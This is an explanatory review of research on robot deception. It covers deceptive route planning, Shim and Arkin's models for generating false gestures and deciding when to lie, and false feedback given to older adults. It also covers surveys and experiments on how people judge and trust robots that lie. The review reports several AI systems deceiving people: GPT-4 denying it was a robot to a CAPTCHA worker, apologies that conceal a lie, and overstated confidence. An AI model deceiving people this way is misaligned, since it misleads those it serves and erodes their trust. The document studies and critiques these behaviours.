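Savas and colleagues' method can also plan when the robot's actions have uncertain results, such as variable travel times. It models the task as a Markov decision process, as Ayub and colleagues did for repeated feints, but optimises a whole route. For exaggeration, each situation has this cost:

1 + probability of the real goal − probability of the likeliest decoy

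The penalty is 0 when the observer is sure the robot is going to a decoy and 2 when the observer is sure of the real goal. A linear program then finds how often the robot should take each action in each situation to minimize the expected total penalty. The plan must also give the robot the best possible chance of reaching its real goal. If several plans are equally deceptive, a second program selects the quickest.

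Savas and colleagues applied the method in a simulation using a map of Manhattan with real traffic speeds. They required an 80 percent chance that the robot would arrive on time. With a limit of 30 minutes, it took a shortest route and did not feint. With 40 minutes, it had time to head for the decoy first. They had tested the method on people, but in simpler scenes. They did not determine how much less deceptive the robot would be if it misjudged which routes the observer considers efficient.

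### Observers that respond

In the methods so far, the observer interprets movement by a fixed rule or, in the tests with people, only watches and guesses. In a *dynamic game*, the robot and the observer both make choices over several stages, each considering the other's likely response. A solution is usually an *equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The even mix of truth and lies in the guessing game about repeated feints is a simple example. A chase is harder to solve because each move both reveals information and changes the players' positions.

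Huang and Zhu's *A dynamic game framework for rational and persistent robot deception* (2021) applies this approach to pursuit and evasion. Lewis and Miller's pirate is a much simpler opponent because it never suspects a trick. A suspicious pirate might wait between two goals instead of chasing the robot towards one. Savas and colleagues note that such equilibria are hard to compute, which generally restricts game-theoretic methods in cybersecurity to small problems.

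Later work gives the observer or the robot more freedom to respond. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) lets the observer interfere with the robot's surroundings. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) keeps a passive observer that expects robots to take the best route, but lets one or more robots adjust how deceptive they are along the way.

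In Cao and colleagues' repeated simulations, the observer learned to recognise planners including Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model and Lewis and Miller's version. Cao and colleagues also repeated the pirate test with observers that had learned for 50, 200 and 400 rounds. The pirate caught every kind of robot more often as the observer improved, but at each stage it caught Cao and colleagues' robots least often.

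They attribute their planner's advantage to its ability to anticipate how the observer will learn. The mathematical argument relies on second-order gradients, which describe how a change in the robot's route would alter the observer's next update. But to save computing time, the program used a first-order approximation that leaves out at least some of these terms. The advantage may therefore come partly from something else, such as the greater variety of the planner's routes.

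## Deceptive gestures, feedback and speech

The route planners hide a robot's destination to protect the robot or its task. Shim and Arkin instead studied a social robot that deceives people only to benefit them. In 2014 and 2015 they published a model of how such a robot might choose its lies, and in 2016 they tested false feedback on older adults.

### Motive, method and opportunity

The model borrows three questions from criminology. As *Robot Deception* explains, a robot needs all three before it deceives anyone:

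- *Motive*: does the situation warrant deceiving this person for their own benefit?
- *Method*: which false actions could the robot perform?
- *Opportunity*: when should it perform one of them?

Shim and Arkin looked for motives in the ways people deceive each other out of kindness. Doctors give placebos, and teachers can improve students' results by expressing inflated expectations of them. A German nursing home has a fake bus stop outside, because residents with Alzheimer's disease sometimes wander off to catch a bus home and are safer waiting there.

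Before the 2014 paper, Shim and Arkin had sorted such cases by how long the deception lasts and how much the deceived person gains. In 2014, they were using this analysis to develop a separate model of motive. In 2015, they used one model for both motive and opportunity.

### Turning a true gesture into a false one

The 2014 model covers the method of deception and describes a non-verbal action as a combination of a gesture, a facial expression and a distance from the person (*proximity*). The robot starts with the true action and changes each part by hiding information (*omission*) or showing false information (*commission*). Bell and Whaley use different names for the same two kinds of deception.

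| Part of the action | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Stand idle, or replace an emotional gesture with a neutral one | Change a detail, such as the object pointed at, or make the opposite gesture |
| Facial expression | Show no emotion, or keep the previous expression | Switch to another of three types: positive, negative or neutral |
| Proximity | Stay put when the true action requires moving | Move to a different distance |

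Suppose a robot should answer a question by holding up three fingers while smiling, about a metre from the person.

1. The robot stores the true gesture as "show hand", with the number of fingers set to three.
2. To deceive by omission, it replaces the gesture with "idle". It shows no fingers, and the person learns nothing.
3. To deceive by commission, it keeps the gesture but changes the number, for example to two. A raised fist would also be commission because it signals zero, whereas an idle arm signals no number at all.
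4. It changes the other parts in the same way. By commission, the smile becomes a negative or neutral expression, and the robot moves within 60 centimetres of the person, to between 1.5 and 2 metres away, or further.
5. It lists every combination of the false parts. A robot with five fingers has five false numbers, two false types of expression and three false distances, which makes 30 combinations by commission alone.
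6. It removes combinations in which the gesture and the face show opposite emotions, such as a sad gesture with a happy face. A number of fingers expresses no emotion, so all 30 remain.
7. When it performs the action, it moves to the new distance first, because walking and gesturing may need the same joints. It then makes the gesture, and holds the facial expression throughout.

The algorithm combines only false parts, so a robot that shows two fingers instead of three would also stop smiling and change its distance, which could make the person suspicious. The model lets a designer leave the face and distance out of an action. But it never checks a false gesture against what the person can see, so the robot might hold up two fingers beside three objects.

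The model pairs "yes" with "no", anger with fear, and happiness with sadness or disgust, but it gives no opposite for waving or surprise, so these gestures have no false version by commission. The two mechanisms also overlap, since replacing a smile with a neutral face counts as either.

Shim and Arkin programmed deceptive gestures for NAO, a small humanoid robot, and showed in simulation how it could point to an orange instead of an apple. They did not test whether the gestures deceived anyone.

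### Choosing when to deceive a disaster victim

Human rescuers sometimes play down a victim's injuries because panic can put the victim in more danger. In 2015, Shim and Arkin proposed a model that would let a rescue robot do the same. It chooses between true and false actions by *case-based reasoning*, in which the robot searches its memory for similar situations and reuses an action that helped. Shim and Arkin preferred this to reinforcement learning because a robot has little time to practise in a disaster, while experts can write its first cases in advance.

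Each case stores three things:

- The *state* describes the victim and the surroundings. In Shim and Arkin's example of a fire, it records whether breathing, pulse, heart rate and room temperature are normal, what emotion the victim's voice expresses, and whether a sensor detects gas.
- The *action* is a true action or one of the false ones produced by the 2014 method.
- The *benefit* is an expert's rating of how much the action helped the victim, from −3 to +3.

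The robot compares the present state with each stored one:

Similarity = Σ(w × k) / Σw

For each feature, k is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, and w is the feature's importance. Related emotions match partly, so fear and sadness score 0.5. For numerical features, k falls as the difference grows. In the example, emotion and temperature each have a weight of 2 and the other four features each have 1, so the weights add up to 8.

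Suppose the robot finds a frightened victim who is breathing normally but has an abnormal pulse and heart rate. The surroundings match those in the first five of its ten stored cases. One of these, case 3, describes another frightened victim, but with normal vital signs. It matches the new victim's case on breathing, emotion, temperature and gas, so its similarity is (1 + 2 + 2 + 1)/8, or 0.75. The table gives scores calculated from the formula because those printed in the paper contain errors.

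| Stored case | Victim's emotion | Similarity | Action | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fear | 0.75 | False | +2 |
| 5 | Sadness | 0.75 | False | 0 |
| 2 | Disgust | 0.625 | False | +1 |
| 1 | Anger | 0.625 | True | −1 |
| The other six | Various | 0.5 | Various | −3 to +3 |

The robot then chooses an action as follows:

1. It takes a fixed number of the most similar cases, say four.
2. It keeps those with a positive benefit, here cases 3 and 2.
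3. It picks one at random, with chances in proportion to the benefits. Case 3 has two chances in three. If no case has a positive benefit, the robot looks at the next four, and it tells the truth if it runs out of cases.
4. It checks the features that differ between the chosen case and the present, and changes the action if a rule requires it.

In the example, the robot picks case 3, which recommends a false action. But one rule requires it to tell the truth when at least two vital signs are abnormal, so the robot acts honestly. An expert rates the result +2, and the robot stores it as a new case. When several cases have the same action and benefit, the robot merges them and ignores any feature that made no difference.

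This worked example is the model's only evaluation, and the ratings in its ten starting cases are experts' predictions of how much each action would help, not observations of real victims. The robot never performs a lie in the example, so no person, robot or simulated victim was deceived. The false actions available to it would not calm anyone. The surroundings are safe, so the true action is a positive display, while the false ones are negative or blank and would hide good news from a frightened person.

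The honesty rule also conflicts with the practice that inspired the model, because rescuers have the most reason to play down a victim's injuries when they are severe. The rule applies only to features that differ from the stored case, so if a case with abnormal vital signs and a well-rated lie matched the present one exactly, the robot would repeat the lie without checking the rule.

The ratings would be hard to obtain in a real disaster, because an expert can see whether a victim became calmer after a lie but not whether the truth would have worked just as well.

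### Happy feedback for wrong answers

In Shim and Arkin's 2016 experiment, a NAO robot used a fixed rule, rather than the case-based model, to decide when to give participants false feedback. The 34 participants were aged 58 to 95, with an average age of 69. They sorted pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease, while answering ten memory questions. For each question, they heard a list of letters that stopped without warning and had to name the third letter from the end.

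The robot responded to the memory answers, not to the pill sorting. In the honest group, it made a happy gesture after a correct answer and a sad one after a mistake. In the deceived group, it did the same until a participant had made more than two mistakes, and then made the happy gesture after mistakes too. It gave false feedback an average of only 1.93 times per person.

After the task, participants rated their workload on six scales. All six averages were lower in the deceived group, three of them significantly. The effect sizes below, in standard deviations, are estimated from the p values, assuming 17 people per group.

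| Rating | Deceived group compared with honest group | p | Estimated effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Lower | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| Time pressure | Lower | 0.009 | 0.95 |
| Frustration | Lower | 0.044 | 0.7 |

These effects are fairly large, but the study is too small to measure them precisely. Only the difference in effort would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six scales.

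The deceived group did not perform better than the honest group, averaging 5.33 correct answers out of ten against 6.6. Shim and Arkin report that the difference was not significant (p = 0.5), but that is hard to believe. With 17 people in each group, the p value could be that high only if nearly everyone had scored either 0 or 10. The printed averages and measures of spread give a p value of about 0.02 or lower, which would mean the deceived group did significantly worse.

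The averages may also be wrong. Two equal groups with these scores would average 5.97, but the paper gives 6.41 for all participants with the robot. Even if the deceived group did worse, the lies may not have been the cause. The robot began lying only after several mistakes, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Shim and Arkin conclude that false feedback reduced frustration and increased engagement. The ratings support the first claim better than the second. Participants in the deceived group said they had worked less hard, perhaps because the task felt easier, or perhaps because they thought they were doing well and stopped trying. The second would be harmful in rehabilitation, where patients often improve through effort. The experiment therefore supports the claim that false feedback makes people more comfortable, but not that it improves their performance or recovery, and the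 participants were not selected as patients.

Each participant also did the task without the robot, getting feedback from a screen that turned green or red. They rated the robot's feedback as more helpful, trustworthy and humanlike than the screen's, and one described "a sense of wanting to please the robot". They answered about one more question correctly with the robot, but this difference was not significant. These comparisons combine the honest and deceived groups, so they do not show that a lie works better when a robot tells it.

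### False force readings in rehabilitation

Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka's 2006 therapy robot deceived patients to make them work harder. Its screen showed less force than they were exerting. For example, if the screen showed four-fifths of the true force, a patient aiming for a reading of 20 newtons would have to push with 25.

Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues report in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* that the false display increased effort and improved rehabilitation outcomes. This supports helpful deception more strongly than Shim and Arkin's experiment does, because the lie changed the behaviour that the therapy targeted. However, the lie worked through an incorrect measurement, so the result provides little evidence about whether false praise or gestures would help. The false display could also lead a patient to push harder than is safe, unless the system limits the true force.

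A system may also help people by exaggerating its confidence. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite research by Vodrahalli in which people working with an artificial agent got better results when it overstated its confidence in its recommendations. In both studies, the participants did not know that the system was deceiving them.

### Lies with signs of nervousness

Human liars sometimes give themselves away through involuntary signs. Psychologists call these signs *leakage* and distinguish them from cues that liars control, such as vague wording. In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose adding imitation leakage to a robot's well-meant lies. They expect this to make the robot seem more human and to hint that it is lying.

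They suggest testing the idea with Mastermind, a game in which a player has 8 to 12 turns to guess a hidden row of four coloured pegs. After each guess, the robot places smaller pegs that show truthfully how close the player came. It also praises the player's strategy, whether or not the guess was any good. The robot would be a Furhat, which has an animated face projected onto its head. While giving false praise, it would show these signs:

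- It widens its eyes in fear and blinks 50 percent more often, at irregular intervals.
- It raises the pitch of certain words by 10 to 15 hertz.
- It pauses for 300 to 500 milliseconds, says "uh" or "well", and repeats or corrects words.

*RoboLeaks* proposes an experiment but reports no results. One group of students would hear false praise with these signs, another would hear it without them, and a third would get only accurate feedback. Esposito and colleagues predict that the signs will make the robot seem more humanlike and intentional, and will increase the students' engagement and performance. They also expect students to find the robot that shows the signs more transparent than the one that gives false praise without them, and to trust it more than that robot but less than the honest one.

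Earlier research gives some support to the prediction about intention, because people were more likely to think a robot had desires or plans if it glanced briefly at an object, as if by accident. The prediction about transparency is more doubtful, because people would have to recognise the signs. Esposito and colleagues cite a review by Levine which found that only higher pitch and wider pupils were particularly reliable signs of human lying. Robots that can change their pupil size are mostly research prototypes. The students would first meet the robot in a neutral state, which might help them notice the change, but they could still mistake it for a technical fault.

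Transparency also conflicts with encouragement. The signs reveal the deception only to students who recognise them, and those students have little reason to feel encouraged by the praise. The signs are also false, since the robot is not nervous. In Danaher's terms, the robot would be using superficial state deception to hint at external state deception.

The proposed experiment has no group in which an honest robot acts nervously, so a rise in humanlikeness could come from the blinking and stammering rather than the lying.

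### Advice from language models

A robot could use a large language model to decide whether to deceive someone. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) compared the advice of six models with the opinions of 82 people recruited online. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude, Llama 2 and Coral, in the versions available in October 2023.

People and models were given four situations. In the two high-risk situations, a robot could give false encouragement to an older adult learning to sort pills, or make a promise it does not intend to keep, that it will catch a child who jumps into a swimming pool. In the two low-risk ones, it could let a child or an older adult win at the board game Connect 4, either by playing badly or by ignoring cheating.

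Most people opposed lying in the high-risk situations, and so did nearly all the models that answered. GPT-3.5 approved of one lie, to a calm child learning to swim. Claude refused to give yes-or-no answers about the swimming child, and Coral refused to answer any of the questions.

Opinions differed more about the games. People were more willing to let the robot lose on purpose, especially to a frustrated opponent, while most of the models chose fair play. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority most often, differing only in two cases where a child had made a bad move. In both, GPT-4 chose losing on purpose, while 54 percent of people opposed it if the child was calm and 52 percent if the child was frustrated. With 82 participants, neither figure is clearly different from an even split, so the two cases are weak evidence of a real disagreement.

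Rogers and colleagues asked each model about each situation only once, although a model may answer the same question differently each time. Their results also apply only to models from 2023. They worry that a robot using such a model could misjudge what people expect in harmless situations, but acknowledge that a stricter standard of honesty might be safer.

A model's advice may also differ from its own behaviour. Rogers and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 denied it and claimed to have a vision impairment. The test involved no robot, but a robot that used a language model to speak could tell a similar lie that its designers had not planned. Shim and Arkin's robot, by contrast, can choose only from a list of false actions that its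 designers can inspect.

### The objection that kind lies are paternalistic

Deceiving people for their own good is paternalistic, because someone else decides what is good for them and withholds the information they would need to disagree. A participant who sees a happy gesture after a wrong answer might have wanted to know that their memory was failing, so they could practise more or see a doctor. Melo Cruz and colleagues accept that a robot's deception may violate respect for persons.

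In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin replies to the ethical case against deception. He grants that Kant's ethics treats lying as fundamentally wrong, but argues that a lie, judged by its consequences, can be valuable when it calms a panicking disaster victim or helps a carer manage a patient with dementia. He adds that the intention in such cases is good, even from the standpoint of people's rights.

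The argument that deception is justified by its consequences is strongest in an emergency, when a person may be unable to weigh the truth and could die if they panic. It is much weaker for a memory exercise, where there is time to ask what the person wants. Appealing to good intentions does not answer the objection that such deception is paternalistic, since paternalism is well-meant by definition. Arkin asks whether good intentions are enough to justify giving a robot the ability to deceive, and says he is trying to start a discussion, not to settle whether robotic deception is justified.

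The participants in Shim and Arkin's experiment were undecided. They rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, in short | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A robot can hide or misrepresent information if this helps people | 3.24 |
| A robot should always be honest | 3.0 |
| A robot can deceive people in an appropriate situation | 3.38 |

Acceptance rose slightly when the statements named a specific context. Shim and Arkin take this to mean that people can accept helpful deception in a clearly defined situation. In these statements, however, the robot would deceive "only to benefit humans", which assumes it is already settled who decides what benefits them.

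Melo Cruz and colleagues asked about the same four situations in three online surveys. In one, with 86 people, the possible deceiver was a human. In another, 82 people read about a robot instead, and Rogers and colleagues compared their answers with those of the language models. In the third, 78 people read about the robot and also watched videos of every situation except the swimming lesson. Melo Cruz and colleagues found that the level of risk and the age of the deceived person both affected whether people accepted deception, but they caution that the situations differed in other ways too, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of either.

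About 74 percent of the 82 people stressed honesty when a robot was teaching an older adult to sort pills. When the robot was playing a game with an older adult, 39 percent thought it could always lie and another 32 percent thought it depended on the circumstances. Many who approved of lying said the older player would have more fun. GPT-3.5 and Claude advised against lying in the game, partly because letting older people win could insult their abilities, a concern close to the paternalism objection. The respondents' average age was 41, so most were judging what a robot might do to someone else.

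*When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable?* proposes a guideline that would allow deception that benefits the deceived person, for example in rescue work or care. The designer would have to justify the deception, and an outside authority, such as a regulator, would have to certify the justification. Certification would guard against designers who merely claim to be helping, but the deceived person would still have no say in the decision.

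People could instead agree in advance to let a robot sometimes give them false encouragement. This would answer much of the objection, but it might weaken the effect by giving them reason to doubt all of the robot's praise. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a robot less after it merely suggested that it could lie.

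## How people respond to robots that lie or cheat

The surveys about Connect 4 and pill sorting asked people what a robot may do to someone else, whereas Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which a robot deceived the participants themselves. The robots cheated at games, gave bad advice, blamed a partner for their own mistakes, invented a police patrol and pretended to have feelings. People generally trusted a robot less once they found out it had misled them, although they often enjoyed being tricked in a game. Many did not consider a robot's claims to have feelings deceptive.

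### The studies in the review

Esposito and colleagues found 439 records in two databases, in searches that ended in early 2024. After removing duplicates, they screened 291 records, assessed 70 reports in detail and kept 16 studies from 2010 to 2023.

Esposito and colleagues included only studies in which the deception was deliberate and the researchers measured its effect on the people deceived. They therefore left out technical work on route planning and studies in which participants imagined a robot deceiving somebody else. They also left out papers not in English. Because they required papers to call the robot's behaviour deceptive, they probably missed much research on lifelike robots that mislead people without anyone intending it. They add that studies with negative results may have gone unpublished, which would make deception look more powerful than it is.

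The reported total is 2,663 participants, but the listed samples add up to 2,834. The difference of 171 equals the number of people in two of Dragan and colleagues' experiments on feints, so the total probably omits those experiments. More than half of the participants, 1,565, took part in a single 2023 study by Andres Rosero. Half of the 16 studies had fewer than 50 people, and many took place at universities.

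Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, and they did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things. One experiment measured trust by counting the tokens people gave a robot, another by whether they took its advice, and others by questionnaire. At least one of Esposito and colleagues' conclusions, that exaggerated praise or altered feedback made people try harder, goes further than the experiments support. In Shim and Arkin's experiment, older adults whom the robot praised for wrong answers reported less effort and did no better at the task.

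Rogers's doctoral dissertation, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024), examines robots that lie to benefit others and how people interact with deceptive systems over time. *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI*, a workshop at IEEE RO-MAN in August 2026, addressed when robot deception is acceptable, and the *International Journal of Social Robotics* confirmed an accompanying special issue.

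### Cheating or malfunction

People who notice a robot doing something false may think it cheated or broke down. In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues compared these reactions in 73 university students who played rock-paper-scissors with Nico, the Yale robot. Nico played fairly with some students and cheated with others, either by changing its gesture or by announcing the wrong result.

The students then answered an open question about whether anything about Nico's behaviour had seemed unusual. Short and colleagues counted the active and passive verbs in the answers, on the theory that people use active verbs for something that acts by its own will. According to Esposito and colleagues, students who saw the gesture change used more active verbs relative to passive ones than either of the other groups. They described a robot that wanted to win and planned how to, whereas students who heard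 a false result more often mentioned design flaws or classification errors.

Verbs are only indirect evidence, since people also say that a printer refuses to print. But the difference makes sense, because a robot that announces the wrong winner could easily have misread the student's gesture. An error is a much less likely explanation when the robot switches from rock to scissors after the student has shown paper, since it must have recognised the paper.

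Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging, but students judged the robot's character more harshly only when it changed its gesture. They could therefore enjoy the disruption without thinking it was deliberate, but they seem to have condemned the robot only when they thought it had cheated on purpose.

In 2011, Marynel Vázquez and colleagues tested a lie that players were not supposed to notice. A robot refereed a multiplayer version of whack-a-mole, a game of fast reactions, for 24 university students. In its honest mode, it announced the real winner of each round. In its *balancing* mode, it named as the winner whoever had lost most often among the players who had responded within half a second. Another version extended the limit to one second.

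Players found it hard to tell the robot referee's honest and balancing modes apart. They became more suspicious when the robot switched from honesty to balancing, but showed no similar change when it switched the other way. Trust rose when honest refereeing followed dishonest refereeing and fell when the order was reversed. The players who were most suspicious after a balancing round also tended to agree that the robot was malfunctioning, so even they may not have suspected a lie.

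These results are tentative because only a few of the 24 students can have experienced any given order, and because Esposito and colleagues report both that there was no interaction effect on suspicion and that the mode and the order interacted.

The referee's lie also shows why it can be hard to tell who benefits from a deception. Esposito and colleagues class it as other-oriented, but each false announcement takes a win from one player and gives it to another. Average ratings of the two modes did not differ significantly, but players who thought their reactions were slow found the balancing mode more appealing and motivating.

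People may be less generous to a robot when they mistake its deception for a malfunction. Byeong June Moon and colleagues had a robot tell 48 people "I am okay" or "I am not okay" in a cheerful or sad voice, which did not always match the words, and then measured donations for the robot. A sad voice reduced donations, and people who took the voice as a sign of malfunction gave slightly less. Words that aroused empathy increased donations.

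Researchers who use a written scenario can tell readers what the robot knew when it spoke, so readers do not have to work out whether it made a mistake. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) studied how 399 ordinary people judged a robot's lie that served no beneficial purpose. They were willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the robot, called its statement a lie, and blamed it about as much as they blamed a human liar. People can therefore regard a robot as a liar, but a player who meets a lying robot may still think it has made a mistake.

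### Bad advice and shifted blame

In a 2023 study with 37 participants, Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi had a robot give wrong suggestions to players of a memory card game. Those who received the wrong suggestions rated the robot as less reliable and had less faith in its abilities. The more wrong suggestions a player received, the less willing they were to accept further suggestions.

One would expect this result from bad advice, whether or not the advice was deceptive. The experiment compared the deceptive robot with one that did not deceive its players. To separate the effect of deception from that of incompetence, it would also need a robot that gave equally bad advice by mistake, and players would need to know which robot they had.

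In a 2017 study by Luc Wijnen and colleagues, a robot that falsely blamed its partner for a mistake also lost trust. The partner probably knew who had made the mistake, so the lie may not have convinced anyone. If it didn't, it was only attempted deception by Carson's definition. The 14 participants may have reacted as much to the unfair accusation as to the lie.

### A false warning about police

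Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard used a more believable lie in 2023. In a driving simulation, a robotic assistant falsely told drivers that there were police on the road, and the drivers found out about the lie afterwards. Twenty people with an average age of 19 took part in person, and 341 with an average age of 36 took part online.

Esposito and colleagues report that 45 percent of the drivers in person (9 people) and 31 percent of those online (about 106) complied with the robot's false warning about police, presumably by keeping to the speed limit. Many who complied in person thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did.

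The baseline is harder to interpret. Esposito and colleagues compare these figures with a study without a robot, in which they say only 11 percent of drivers exceeded the limit. That would mean nearly nine in ten drivers kept to the limit without any warning, and the robot's lie made people drive faster. Their conclusion that the lie clearly influenced drivers makes more sense if 11 percent was the share who did not speed. In that case, compliance was about four times as high with the robot in person and nearly three times as high online.

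Esposito and colleagues suggest that trust or the robot's authority may explain why more people complied in person. But only 20 people took part in person, so the difference of 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the two groups also differed in age. The comparison with the baseline has a similar weakness, because the baseline drivers took part in a separate study.

Even a reliable difference would be evidence more about warnings than about deception. People could not know while driving that the warning was false, so a true one would probably have affected them in the same way. The effects of the lie itself appear only after people discover it.

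### Apologies after a lie

Once drivers knew about the lie, the robot responded in one of five ways:

- It gave no apology.
- It gave a basic apology.
- It gave an emotional apology.
- It apologised and explained why it had lied.
- It apologised without admitting that it had deceived the driver.

Trust fell whichever response the robot gave, both in person and online. The in-person test could have had only about four drivers per response, too few for a useful comparison. Online, the apology without an admission had a significantly different effect from the other responses.

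Esposito and colleagues do not make the direction of this difference clear. They write in the text that this apology left trust at a lower level, but in their summary of the statistics they write that the *change* in trust was lower, which could mean that drivers lost less trust. A smaller loss would be easier to explain. If the robot apologises without admitting that it lied, a driver can still blame a faulty sensor. The other apologies confirm that the robot lied, and saying nothing may seem indifferent. If this explanation is right, the robot keeps some of the driver's trust by hiding its first deception.

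An emotional apology is also partly false because the robot pretends to feel regret, and so is an explanation that refers to what the robot wanted. In Rosero's study with 1,565 people, participants blamed robots less and lost less moral trust in them when the robots justified their actions this way, even if the participants disagreed with a decision. A robot could therefore repair the damage from one false impression by creating another, which might cause further damage if people noticed.

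### Repairing trust after mistakes

Most of the evidence on how robots can regain trust concerns errors and other failures, not lies. Even for these, the results are mixed. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) lists seven studies of robots' apologies. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found that they did not, and one found that an apology damaged trust further.

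Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, in which a robot violated people's trust several times and tried to repair it with apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None of the four fully restored people's belief in the robot's integrity, and trust did not return to its earlier level. The robot may have failed again before people had time to recover. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust drops especially sharply if a robot makes a promise and then breaks it.

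The timing of trust repair also matters. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency in which a robot led people out of a building. Fewer people followed the robot if it tried to repair their trust after a failure than if it did so during the failure. A robot can explain a wrong turn as it makes one, but it cannot easily do the same with a lie, because the explanation would reveal the deception.

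Research on people suggests that repairing trust also depends on how the offender presents the offence. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) applied this idea to a robot that broke a promise in a competitive game and then tried to restore trust. A broken promise is closer to deception than a navigation error, because the other player may suspect that the robot never meant to keep it.

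Researchers disagree most about denial. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies in which a robot accepts the blame can work better than denial, and denial sometimes works worse than no response at all. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports the opposite for maintaining trust after a failed delivery. High trust had a 0.88 probability of staying high after a denial, compared with 0.83 after a short explanation and 0.74 after a long one. If trust was already low, a long explanation worked best, but its probability of raising trust again was only 0.1, compared with 0.04 for apologies and promises.

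The results may differ from those of Wijnen's experiment because of whom the robot blames and whether the person can check the claim. A delivery robot can blame circumstances that the customer never sees, whereas Wijnen's robot blamed the person in front of it. Denial may therefore preserve trust only when people believe it, and if the robot was at fault, the people who believe it are deceived. The delivery paper advises against denial in that case, even though denial was the best way to keep trust high in its model.

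### Pretended feelings

Katie Winkle and colleagues studied false claims that nobody exposed as lies. In two experiments in 2021, with 92 and 121 participants, they had a robot encourage people to exercise. One version said it was pleased and excited to work with the person. Another claimed to share the person's exercise preferences, such as working out alone. A third made no social conversation.

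Both sociable versions of the robot got people to do more voluntary repetitions than the unsociable one, and both were rated as more expert and trustworthy. Most participants thought the robot either wasn't deceptive or was deceptive in an acceptable way. When people compared several versions, the vast majority thought none of them was deceptive, and the most common reason they gave was that the robot was only a machine.

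If people took "I'm excited" as a polite phrase, the robot created no false belief, and the experiment provides little evidence about lying. It may mainly show that people prefer a sociable exercise partner to a silent one. To find out whether deception contributed, researchers would have to ask people what they thought the robot felt, or include an equally friendly robot that claimed no feelings.

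People can also become attached to a robot while knowing that it is a machine. Anouk van Maris and colleagues examined this in studies published in 2020 and 2021, each with 14 older adults. The robot expressed emotion through its voice, head position, arm movements and posture. Attachment was generally low. Neither attachment nor distress changed significantly over time, and people's negative feelings decreased. But a few participants were strongly attached from the beginning and remained so, and even people with little attachment said they would miss the robot.

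These averages are reassuring about the typical participant, but the ethical concern is mostly about the few people who become strongly attached to the robot. A study of 14 people can easily miss a serious effect that occurs in one person in twenty. It also cannot show what happens after months of contact, or when someone takes the robot away.

In 2014, Birgit Endrass and colleagues tested whether people notice false facial expressions by showing 96 people genuine and false smiles on a robot. Participants rated lopsided smiles as less happy than symmetrical ones, regardless of what the eyes did. They seem to have looked mainly at the mouth, so a designer who wanted a false smile to pass as real would need to make it symmetrical.

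### Which deceptions people approve of

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, turned Danaher's three categories into short stories. They recruited people online and analysed the answers of 498, aged 18 to 84. Each person read one story:

- *A lie about the world.* Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot says that he will be home soon.
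- *A hidden ability.* Alex rents a holiday home where a robot does the cleaning. Unknown to Alex, it records video as it works, even when Alex is there.
- *A pretended state.* A robot in a home goods store helps a worker called Anita carry a couch. It complains that it will be sore tomorrow, though it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also suggested justifications for what the robot did. The percentages below are of the people who read each story, and the "common" justifications are those that matched the researchers' main themes.

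| | Lie to Maria | Hidden recording | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Offered a common justification | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it could not be justified | 6% | 36% | 23% |

People found the lie to Maria roughly as deceptive as the robot's complaints, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaints. They justified the lie by saying it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. Nearly all the common justifications for the complaints were that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. Some people defended the recording as a way to check the cleaning or to protect the house, since the story mentioned recent robberies.

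Opinions about the lie to Maria varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. The story made the lie easier to accept because it ruled out ignoring her question or calling her doctor every time. It left out changing the subject, one of the mildest steps in Dresser's ranking of deceptions by carers. People might have approved of the lie less if they had considered that option.

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot's pretended feelings are deceptive, so Rosero and colleagues expected more uncertainty about the complaints than about the other two cases. But the share of unsure readers was similar for all three stories, between 20 and 23 percent. Perhaps more surprisingly, 22 percent said the robot was not deceptive when it told Maria that her dead husband was coming home. Some of them may have thought that a kind or programmed falsehood does not count as deception.

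### What the stories leave mixed together

Each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in much more than the type. The lie was meant to protect Maria, the secret recording invaded Alex's privacy, and the complaints left a person to do the robot's work. The ratings may therefore reflect who gained and who was harmed. Stories in which a robot hid a harmless ability or lied to a patient to sell medicine might have reversed the order of the ratings.

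When Rosero and colleagues asked readers which behaviour they had judged, only between 60 and 72 percent named the intended one. Some of the others may have been reacting to something else in the story.

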